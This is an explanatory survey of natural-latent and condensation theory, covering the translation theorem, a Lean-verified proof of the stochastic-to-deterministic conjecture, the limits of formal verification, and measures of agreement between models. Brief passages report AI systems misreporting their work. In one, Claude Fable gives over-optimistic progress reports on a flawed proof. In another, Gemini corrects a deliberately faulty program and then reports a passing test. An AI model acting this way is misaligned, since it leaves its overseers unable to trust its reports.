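Rare errors can break the exact version. Suppose the second camera has a fault and wrongly shows or hides the diamond once in every thousand photographs. All 16 combinations can now occur, so the two blocks merge into one and the largest exactly redundant variable is constant. The approximate version still holds. The variable recording whether the first photograph shows the diamond still mediates perfectly, and seeing only the second photograph leaves just 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it.

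A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model contains many concepts, each relevant to different observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers models with many latents, each connected to its own group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of a theorem in that theory.

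### Translating between two models

Wentworth and Lorell apply these results to two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses.

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide some of what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of every combination of their values. It also assumes that each agent's latent mediates between the two parts in that agent's model. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, including other observations. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

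One direction follows from the definition of a smallest mediator. If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observations, so he can add both calculations to his own model, and they will always give the same result there too. His latent mediates between the observations, so by the core theorem it determines Alice's latent.

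The other direction shows that the condition is also necessary. Suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. So Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since the theorem already assumes that it mediates, it is a natural latent.

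The proof depends on Bob being free to choose his latent. If Alice and Bob both happen to track the diamond and the first camera's speck, they can translate each other's latents perfectly, although neither latent is natural. If Bob tracks the second camera's speck instead, he and Alice still make identical predictions about the photographs, but his latent leaves a full bit of hers undetermined. They can still translate the part about the diamond. This is a small version of Quine's problem, and the theorem identifies a part of the two models that must match.

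The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is also necessary. A constant is a function of anything Bob might use, but it is a natural latent only if the two observations are independent.

Reading a human concept out of an AI system requires only the first direction, with the person as Alice and the AI system as Bob. In this case, the core theorem requires the AI system's latents to mediate and the human concept to be redundant. The human concept doesn't have to mediate as well. Small failures of mediation and redundancy increase the bound only slightly, but the theorem as stated requires the two agents' predictions to match exactly.

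### Using the theorem to check a mapping

The theorem gives a condition under which a translation must exist and limits how inaccurate the best one can be. Researchers can calculate a human concept's redundancy error from the observations alone, before they look inside the model or ask anyone to label its internal states. If the premises hold, they then know roughly how accurate a translation they should be able to find. Suppose a model of Carol's coin has a variable for the bias, and a researcher's method for reading the majority out of the model is wrong 30% of the time. A method that is wrong at most 6% of the time must exist, so the researcher should look for it rather than conclude that the model lacks the information. If a thorough search fails, one of the premises is probably false.

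But the theorem does not find the translation or limit its complexity. When Bob uses the raw photograph X₁ as his latent, a function exists that computes whether the diamond is there, but the recognition happens entirely in the function. Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty in networks with random weights, where a flexible enough mapping could supply an algorithm that the network did not have. The guarantee therefore covers both models that use a concept and models that only store data from which it could be computed. To tell them apart, researchers still need to limit the mapping's complexity and compare the results with those from untrained networks.

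The theorem also doesn't show that a natural latent exists for any particular pair of observations, or which pairs to try. Two flips of Carol's coin, for example, have no good natural latent. Researchers have to establish that a concept such as injury is redundant across some pair of observations before they can apply the theorem to it.

The theorem also doesn't connect natural latents to human words. Wentworth and Lorell write that agents who want to communicate "still need to do the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. A natural latent is unique only up to relabelling, so even for a latent with two values, the theorem doesn't determine which value means "present" and which means "absent".

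A word may also fail to match the latent at all. If a thief could have left a flawless fake on the pedestal, the natural latent for the two photographs is whether they show what looks like a diamond, and the owner can't tell from either photograph whether it is real. To make the real diamond's presence a natural latent, the owner would need a different pair of observations, such as tests of the stone's hardness and heat conduction. Nobody would have to carry out these tests, since the theorem is about predicted observations. But the owner and the AI system would have to agree on what the tests would show, and they would disagree after a theft that only the AI system had detected.

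## A conjecture settled by machine-checked proof

The theorem about translating between Alice's and Bob's models uses a deterministic definition of natural latents, under which each observation nearly determines the latent's value. The exact bias of Carol's coin doesn't meet this definition, because 1,000 flips leave its later decimal places uncertain. A looser, stochastic definition requires only that someone who has seen one observation learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with a comparable error. Their first proof was wrong, and in August 2026 Lorell published a new one that a computer had checked.

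### The bounty and the first proof

A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the post that announced the first proof, illustrates the conjecture with the temperature of a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about your skin from the mirror. If you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. The conjecture implies that there is a coarser variable that is a deterministic natural latent, in this case whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if fog and goose pimples appear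 at about the same temperatures.

Both definitions use the same mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ). They differ in the redundancy errors:

| | First redundancy error | Second redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | I(Λ;X₂\|X₁) | I(Λ;X₁\|X₂) |
| Deterministic | H(Λ\|X₁) | H(Λ\|X₂) |

The conjecture is easy to prove if all the stochastic errors are exactly zero, because the possible pairs of observations then fall into separate blocks, and the block number is a deterministic natural latent. The hard part is showing that small stochastic errors also lead to small deterministic ones.

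In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture. They would accept a deterministic error two or three times the stochastic one, as long as it shrank to zero when the stochastic error did. Theorems about deterministic latents are simpler, but stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. With a proof, researchers could search for stochastic latents and then use the theorems about deterministic ones.

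Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof that August, with a factor of 9. Its first step, resampling, discards the latent's value and draws a new one based on a single observation. In the bathroom example, this means looking at the mirror and picking a temperature at random from those that usually go with a mirror in that state. The new latent depends on the mirror alone, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. According to an earlier result of theirs, the other errors grow by at most a fixed factor.

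The second step is to look for a latent that is at least as good as the resampled one and for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same observation, merging them doesn't increase any error. Once all such values are merged, the observation determines the latent's value.

Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. Two weeks later, they cited it when they introduced their paper on the translation theorem, which uses the deterministic definition. The theorem's proof doesn't depend on the conjecture, but without the conjecture they could not be sure that the deterministic definition covered every case that the stochastic one did.

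### Twenty hours of reading

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared first, so they decided to work through it and improve the factor of 9. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

The flaw was in the proof of the earlier result about resampling. The proof used an approximation to the KL divergence that works when two distributions give each outcome nearly the same probability. It shrank the probabilities towards zero to make the differences between them small, but the approximation's accuracy depends on their ratios, which shrinking doesn't change. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 4% and the other gives it 1%, shrinking both a hundredfold gives 0.04% and 0.01%, and the first is still four times the second.

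Harwood and Gillen also had a numerical counterexample, in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples and attributed them to rounding errors. One of the counterexample's two finders had thought the same and spent a day looking for the mistake in his code. The software they used for high-precision arithmetic had a bug, but the counterexample still held when they worked around it. With Lorell's help, they found cases where the error grew without limit, so allowing a larger factor would not fix the step.

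This refuted the proof but not the conjecture, so Harwood and Gillen looked for distributions in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. The worst distribution they found resembles a fair coin flip and a witness's report of it that is wrong 11% of the time. The report leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the flip, and the two share the other 0.5 bits.

One possible latent is a noisy vote. If the flip and the report agree, the vote matches them 95% of the time. If they disagree, the vote is heads or tails at random. Here are its errors and those of two simpler latents, in bits.

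| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors added together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that never changes | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| The flip | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The noisy vote, by the stochastic definition | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.275 |
| The noisy vote, by the deterministic definition | 0.070 | 0.935 | 1.005 |

No function of the flip and the report has a deterministic total below 0.5. The four combinations of flip and report form a two-by-two grid, with each square labelled by the function's value. Each row or column with two different labels adds 0.25 bits to the redundancy errors. Any labelling that uses more than one value has at least two such rows or columns, so its redundancy errors total at least 0.5 bits. The best deterministic total is therefore about 1.82 times that of the noisy vote (0.500/0.275).

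Searches with three values for each observation gave ratios of about 1.79. After tens of hours of automated searching, Harwood and Gillen thought the conjecture was probably true, but they had no promising way to prove it.

One idea was to use only the simplest deterministic latents. A constant has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), and a copy of one observation has a total error equal to the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing the other. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these errors. A reader showed that this fails for larger observations. Suppose two strings of 2,000 random bits have the same first 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but the simple latents all have errors of 1,000 bits.

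Harwood and Gillen suggested in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might succeed within a year or two. It took seven months.

### From 1,771 to less than 7

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write formal statements and proofs in Lean. On 11 August 2026, he published a theorem about any two observations with finitely many possible values. For any such pair, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most C times the total stochastic error of any latent, where C is the same for every distribution. The proof gives C = 1,771.

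This bound is finite, as the conjecture required, but very loose. For Carol's coin, the exact bias has no mediation error. Someone who has seen either batch of 1,000 flips learns about half a bit more about the bias from the other, so the stochastic errors total about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 1,771 bits. But the two batches share only about 4 bits of information, so a variable that never changes already has a total error of about 4 bits.

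Other contributors soon began to lower C. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, helped one of them reach 698, and later proofs lowered it to 517, then 96, and then below 7. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the best possible value was about 1.84, close to Harwood and Gillen's 1.82. But a contributor found that it had to be at least 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. The lower bound is now above 2, which puts the best value between 2 and 7. With the bias as the stochastic latent, a factor of 7 still guarantees nothing useful about Carol's coin, whereas a factor of 2 would guarantee a total error of about 2 bits.

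Machine checking let people trust these results without following the arguments. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the conjecture, and Fable had reported a similar result with a large constant. He didn't trust it and asked for a version in Lean. Fable found and repaired dozens of flaws, and kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. After a week he gave up, unable to tell how much of the argument was valid. Lorell's proof was no easier to read, but it passed Lean's check.

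### A stricter version that fails

One contributor disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, because a small error of one kind can then offset a large error of another. He wanted a deterministic latent whose mediation error was no larger than the stochastic latent's, and whose redundancy error was larger by at most a constant factor. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, also an Anthropic model.

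It uses a fair bit and a noisy copy, such as the coin flip and the witness's report. The stochastic latent reveals the flip with probability p and is otherwise blank. When it is blank, the flip and the report still share 0.5 bits, so the mediation error is (1 − p) × 0.5. When it isn't blank, it gives someone who has seen only the report the remaining 0.5 bits about the flip, so one redundancy error is p × 0.5. The other redundancy error is zero, because someone who knows the flip learns nothing about the latent from the report.

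If p is 0.01, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.495 and a redundancy error of 0.005. A deterministic latent has to match that mediation error, which rules out a constant latent, since its mediation error is 0.5. By the argument about the grid, every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.5, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's. In general the ratio is 1/p, so no fixed factor bounds it as p approaches zero.

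The stochastic latent succeeds by randomly mixing two deterministic ones, the flip and a constant, which a deterministic latent can't do. Lorell's theorem still holds because the mixture's total error is an average of the two totals, and an average can't be smaller than both. Here the total is 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5, the same as for either latent alone. The stricter version is also harder to refute if it allows a little extra mediation error, because a constant is then good enough when p is small.

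The contributor agreed that his version was false and turned to a weaker one. The counterexample is short enough to check by hand, so settling this did not require Lean.

### What Lean checks

Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of its logic. Someone verifying a result also has to check that the proof contains no "sorry", a keyword that marks a gap, and check which axioms it relies on. When Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the proof of the 698 bound from a clean copy, it found no gaps and only Lean's three standard axioms. But the 698 bound was in a separate theorem, and the main theorems that other files could use still had 1,771, so anyone citing one of those for the 698 bound would have been wrong even though the proof was valid.

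*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) relates trust in Lean's logic to an earlier result that the logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory is consistent together with the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large sets. The program that implements the logic could also contain errors. Xena mentions a soundness bug, which could let Lean accept an invalid proof, that Lean's main developer explained in August 2026. The Comparator tool offers more protection against proofs that exploit weaknesses in the software, and its online version runs several kernels.

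A formal statement can also differ from the intended one, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. That version had no valid proof, but *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a misleading statement that does have one. It imitates Goldbach's conjecture, the unsolved problem of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a statement that requires the sum of two primes *minus* the target to be zero looks like Goldbach's conjecture but is much weaker. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards. For a target of 20, 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernels accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 equalled only one of 999,998 targets, the number 6.

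In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends that people focus on checking the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

### Checking the statement about latents

The best evidence that Lorell's statement was right came from someone who had written the conjecture in Lean himself, without AI, before Lorell published. He added a little code to connect the two versions, so that Lorell's proof also proved his, and ran the result through Comparator. If Lorell's definitions had accidentally made the theorem trivial, it should have been impossible to derive the other version from it. They could still both have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but this is much less likely than a mistake in one version. Other readers read the statement and definitions and thought they were correct.

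A later extension shows that a mistake can get past such a reading. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, another contributor proved a bound in Lean for any number of observations. He had read the formal statement and was satisfied with it, but then noticed that the proof covered only weak natural latents, which can be recovered from all the observations except one. He had meant strong natural latents, which can be recovered from any single observation.

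The difference is easy to miss because the two conditions are the same with two observations and differ only when there are more. Suppose three people each know two digits of a three-digit code, and each is missing a different digit. Any two of them can work out the code together, so it meets the weak condition, but it fails the other condition because nobody can work it out alone. The contributor later extended the proof to cover both conditions and everything between them. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed the original mistake, because the theorem about weak latents was true.

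Engineers who work with proof assistants had warned about this in general terms in January 2026. A proof that a program behaves correctly may assume that the program eventually stops, for example, and be useless if it doesn't. An AI system may also replace the problem with an easier one. The engineers had asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a sorting program with a deliberate error. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the corrected version and reported success.

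Published collections of AI-written proofs have similar gaps. In a post on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's example of a paper from OpenAI's October release. The paper's main claim is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, includes a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

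A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A valid Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument works. This problem doesn't arise for Lorell's theorem, because he published no written argument.

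Authors can make the statement easier to check. *Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* (2026), which studies a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, like the coin and the witness, puts its formal statements in a separate file. That file repeats every definition the paper introduces and otherwise uses only Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. A public registry then checks that the proofs establish exactly those statements. The paper also lists the parts of its argument that are not in Lean, so readers know where to rely on the written version.

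### A proof without an explanation

Lorell declined to write his proof in ordinary prose, joking that it was "not suitable for even impolite human company", but he hopes to find a simpler one. One reader asked whether the proof was difficult because a theory that would make it short is missing, or because the conjecture is unnatural. Lorell didn't know. He expects a proof of a nearly optimal bound to be more informative, since a proof that gives a bound of 500 when the true value is about 2 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

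He would also like a constructive proof, which would show how to build the deterministic latent. For now, a researcher who finds a stochastic natural latent in some data knows that there is a deterministic one whose error is within a known factor, but still has to search for it.

Opinions differ on how much the result matters. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell said they had been stuck on the conjecture for months and planned to build most of their later work on it. One contributor who worked on the problem after Lorell's proof used many tokens of model output but spent little of his own time on it. He doubts that it is particularly important for the study of natural abstractions compared with much of the remaining work.

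## Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

The translation theorem about Alice and Bob applies to a person and a neural network only if they divide the world into the same two observations, agree on their probabilities, and use latents that mediate between the observations. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether any of these conditions hold. *Introduction*, the first post in a 2026 series on natural latents, says the hoped-for progress from theorems to predictions to experiments "mostly hasn't happened yet".

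### Agreement on predictions

A video predictor assigns probabilities to future observations, and people can express theirs as betting odds. People can't give odds on every possible pair of photographs of the vault, but the observations can be coarser, such as whether each photograph shows a diamond. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2% chance that the two photographs disagree, the predictor assigns this a probability of 1%, and both distributions make "diamond" and "no diamond" equally likely. The KL divergence between the distributions is then about 0.006 bits.

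Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorem can fail when agreement is only approximate. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The million-bit message is a nearly perfect natural latent under Alice's beliefs, but under Bob's a constant is nearly perfect, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit.

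Yet their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits. If the output does copy the input, Bob assigns each of the first 50 or so matches a probability of one half, and then accepts Alice's theory. He would need only 0.005% more bits than Alice to record all the inputs and outputs. By that measure they nearly agree, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. One reader doubted that this was a flaw, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change the concepts neuroscientists use for the brain.

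The problem is milder for coarse observations. The proof uses agreement only to transfer the redundancy condition from the person's model to the AI system's, and researchers could instead test that condition directly by having the predictor generate pairs of photographs, asking people to label each photograph separately, and counting how often the labels differ. If they differ 2% of the time, one label leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the other. If the predictor's latents also mediate perfectly, the best way of reading the label from them is wrong at most 7% of the time. But this error rate is an average over the predictor's distribution of photographs, so the errors could include every theft.

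### Dividing the world into observations

Chan and colleagues objected that the definitions depend on how a researcher divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles move along a line near a common centre. The centre's position varies with a standard deviation of 100 centimetres, and each particle's distance from the centre varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If everything is Gaussian, the particles' positions x₁ and x₂ share about 6.1 bits of information. All of this shared information comes from the centre, and either particle's position is enough to locate the centre to within about a centimetre.

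Someone could instead describe the particles by their average position and their separation:

m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and r = x₁ − x₂

The variables m and r contain the same information as x₁ and x₂, but they are independent of each other. The best natural latent between them is therefore a constant, and the centre no longer counts as something the two observations share.

Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because things mostly affect their neighbours. He thought it made no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and an agent's senses don't normally mix them either. Researchers can still redescribe each patch separately, since this doesn't change what the patches have in common.

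One of the critics answered that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. This description is reasonable, but the centre of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are. The critic also pointed out that many local changes of variables, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can together mix all the variables. A physicist who joined the discussion said that attempts to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face the same problem, and that several researchers working on it also rely on spatial locality.

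Locality gives less guidance on how to divide text into parts. Wentworth and Lorell treat the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between two random sets of a thousand or more dogs, because either set is enough to estimate them. A researcher who divides sentences into first word, second word and so on is looking for a different kind of latent. Studying the person and the model doesn't determine which division to use, so a careful experimenter would fix several in advance and report which concepts are natural latents under all of them.

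### Testing for mediation

Only the AI system's latents have to mediate, and a network's complete activations will often do so trivially, because they may contain a copy of one observation. To test a smaller set of activations, Λ, researchers could train one program to predict the second photograph from Λ alone, and another to predict it from Λ and the first photograph. If adding the first photograph improves the predictions, Λ probably doesn't mediate. But neither result is conclusive, because a weak program may fail to use the information in its inputs.

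It also helps to know how small the errors could be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an equation that holds for any latent and any two observations:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the stochastic redundancy errors, and the right side is the information the latent contains about the observations, minus the information the observations share with each other, plus the mediation error. In the earlier example of a witness who misreports one coin flip in ten, the flip and the report share 0.531 bits. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses a result Wyner published in 1975 to show that the simplest latent that mediates perfectly contains 0.873 bits about them. A perfect mediator has no mediation error, so its redundancy errors add up to at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

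When two Gaussian observations are almost perfectly correlated, every latent has at least one error of about 0.2 bits or more. A researcher who measures an error of that size may therefore have found the best possible latent. Real data are not Gaussian, and nobody has a general formula for the minimum error on them.

### Finding latents by resampling

Checking the conditions requires a candidate latent. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to construct one from the probabilities of the observations alone. The method redraws each observation at random, given all the others, and uses all the redrawn observations together as the latent. Suppose the observations are three batches of 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. To redraw the first batch, one picks a bias that is plausible given the second and third batches, generates 500 new rolls with that bias, and then does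 the same for each of the other batches. The redrawn rolls still carry information about the bias, but not about the chance details of the original rolls.

The post proves a bound for this step when there are three or more observations. If some latent has a small mediation error and a small redundancy error, the resampled latent's errors are at most a weighted sum of the two, with weights of 9 and 7. So if the resampled latent's errors are large enough, no good natural latent exists. Harwood and Gillen refuted a different step, which redrew the latent from a single observation.

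The post includes a test on simulated data, with 24 noisy measurements of one Gaussian variable. The noise had half the standard deviation of the variable.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error, one measurement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The variable that generated the data | 0 | 2.139 |
| The resampled measurements | 0.001 | 2.131 |

The resampled latent did about as well as the true variable, although the method had no access to it. Neither is a good natural latent for 24 separate measurements, because one noisy measurement gives much less information than all 24. The bound rules out any latent with both errors below about 0.13 bits. If the measurements were split into two groups of twelve, the true variable's redundancy error would fall to 0.49 bits.

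Resampling also partly fixes the problem with the million-bit channel. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. The general version of this result is weak because its bound grows with the number of observations.

When a reader asked how the method would apply to Llama, a language model from Meta, the reply was that researchers would typically find an internal signal by some other method and then check whether it meets the conditions. Resampling is mainly useful for ruling out better latents. Whether to check the conditions by sampling data or by analysing the network's mechanism was still an open question. Other researchers have trained autoencoders on pairs of synthetic images to separate what both images show from what only one shows. This demonstrates that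 a network can learn to extract shared variables when it is designed to, but not that ordinary training produces them.

In a discussion of the translation theorem, Wentworth warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He gave no detailed argument there. Elsewhere he has said that findings about today's networks may not carry over to later ones. For example, if a future model in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other, its words will relate to events in the world very differently.

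The theorem still holds for any two variables, including two pieces of text. But a natural latent between two texts may be a pattern of wording, whereas people want to find concepts of things like dogs or diamonds. If Wentworth is right, a failed test on a language model would be weak evidence against the theory. This makes the theory harder to test, since language models are among the AI systems people most need to understand.

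### Condensation

Natural latents might also be the wrong definition of a concept. The main alternative is condensation, Eisenstat's 2025 theory of collections of latents. Each latent has a scope, the set of observations it helps to describe. Answering a question about some observations requires reading every latent whose scope includes any of them. The collection is a perfect condensation if this never takes more bits than the entropy of those observations. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together, so that even a simple question may require decompressing everything.

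Suppose four cameras photograph a building. Every photograph shows an alarm light, which is either red or green. Cameras 1 and 2 also show whether the diamond is in the vault, and cameras 3 and 4 show whether a guard is in the hall. Each lens has a speck of dust on its left or right side. These seven facts are independent and contain one bit each. Here are the bits one has to read under three ways of storing the facts.

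| Question about | Entropy | Each photograph stored whole | Light, diamond and guard in one bundle | Light, diamond and guard stored by scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Photographs 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Photographs 1 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| All four | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last arrangement is a perfect condensation. No natural latent exists for all four photographs together, because a mediator has to include both the diamond and the guard, and no single photograph shows both. The alarm light can be recovered from every photograph, but it doesn't explain why photographs 1 and 2 agree about the diamond.

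*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) proves that the two theories are closely related. Bundling all the latents that affect more than one observation gives a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from any three of the four photographs. A condensation also gives an ordinary natural latent for any group of observations with no further internal structure. Photographs 1 and 2 form such a group, and their natural latent is the light and the diamond together. The natural latent for photographs 1 and 3 is the light alone.

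The theories also agree on how much is unique. Two perfect condensations must contain the same information about the light, and the same information about the light and diamond together, but not necessarily the same information about the diamond alone. One could store "the diamond is there" and the other "the diamond is there exactly when the light is green". Given the light, each determines the other, so both get a perfect score. The second concept resembles "grue", and neither theory rules it out.

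Shallow Review's *Natural Abstractions* also lists factored space models, developed by Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and colleagues. These describe the world as a set of independent factors and treat every other variable as a function of some of them. Two variables are structurally independent if they share no factors. This framework can sometimes exclude the grue-like concept. If the diamond is there 90% of the time under either light, then "the diamond is there exactly when the light is green" is true 90% of the time under a green light and 10% under a red one. The grue-like concept therefore depends on the light, so it and the light can't both be factors. With even odds, as in the table, either the diamond or the grue-like concept can be a factor alongside the light.

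Condensation has had some tests on networks. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) used condensation's score to compare features from sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and random directions. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories, both in a small network and in GPT-2. On random passages from the web, no method found anything shared by several word positions. Kirchner warns that this may only mean that word positions were a poor choice of observations.

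Principal component analysis scored best on a test in which GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word. The shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, and each method could use only four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder used each feature to detect one word, while principal component analysis divided the whole list in four different ways, which conveyed more information. The score therefore depends partly on whether a method suits the form of the concept. Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim that two collections with good scores contain the same concepts.

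In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) asks for less artificial examples and describes cases where concepts don't match one to one. One case is a random walk, which goes up or down by one at each step. One model might record the walk's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while another divides the walk at different points. Both models explain the walk well. Eisenstat expects that latents in one model would have no exact counterparts in the other, but that a few latents in one would nearly determine each latent in the other.

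### Evidence for a definition

Theorems about natural latents and theorems about condensation can both be correct, because they concern different definitions. Lean can check the theorems, but it can't determine which definition fits the concepts that people and networks use. To determine that, researchers need cases where the definitions imply different predictions.

Kirchner suggests training two autoencoders from different seeds and checking whether their concepts agree in the way condensation predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues found a shared region behind unstable features, which loosely resembles condensation's guarantee about groups of latents, although they were not testing the theory. The work on Gaussian latents predicts that as two views of a scene become less alike, the best shared concept will lose its components one at a time instead of gradually blurring.

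Researchers could test this with less compute by training many small networks on the four cameras' photographs and using linear probes to check whether each network stores the diamond's presence or the grue-like alternative. Neither is a weighted sum of the other and the colour of the light, so the probes would easily distinguish a network that stores only the light and the diamond's presence from one that stores only the light and the alternative. If the networks split between the two, the theories are right to guarantee agreement only about the light and diamond together. If nearly all of them store the diamond's presence, even when both options are equally efficient, networks share a bias that neither natural latents nor condensation explains.

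## Agreement between models as a stand-in for ground truth

One proposal is to treat a concept as real if independently trained models share it. If a hundred separately trained networks all stored the diamond's presence and none stored the grue-like alternative, we would conclude under this proposal that the diamond's presence is a real feature of the scene and the alternative is not. This test needs neither human labels nor a definition of a concept. Scientists reason similarly when two laboratories get the same temperature with different thermometers. But if both thermometers came from the same faulty batch, the laboratories would agree on a wrong temperature.

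Most studies of agreement give two models the same items, such as 1,000 photographs, and score how similarly the models arrange them, rather than comparing one concept at a time.

### Two scores

Nobody can compare two networks' activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their order is arbitrary. Researchers instead compare relations between items within each network. For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, they list the k items closest to item i in model A, N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common over all n items:

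overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose there are 1,000 items and k is 10, so each item has 999 possible neighbours. If the models are unrelated, each of the ten neighbours in A's list has a 10/999 chance of also being in B's. The lists then share 10 × 10/999 ≈ 0.1 items on average, and dividing by k gives a chance level of 10/999, or about 0.01.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the similarities between all pairs of items. Let K_ij be the inner product of A's activations for items i and j, after subtracting A's average activation, and let L_ij be the same for B. Then

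CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

with each sum taken over all i and j. CKA is 1 if B's similarities are a fixed positive multiple of A's, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's activations doesn't change it.

The two scores can disagree completely. Here are two imaginary models that each represent six items by a single number.

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0 | 10 |
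| Ruby | 1 | 11 |
| Cat | 10 | 0 |
| Dog | 11 | 1 |
| Bus | 20 | 20 |
| Lorry | 21 | 21 |

With one neighbour per item, the overlap is 1, the maximum, since both models put the diamond next to the ruby, the cat next to the dog and the bus next to the lorry. But CKA is only 0.25, because A has the animals in the middle and B has the gems there. Assigning B's six numbers to the items at random would give an average of 0.2 on either score.

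### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known source of this proposal is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

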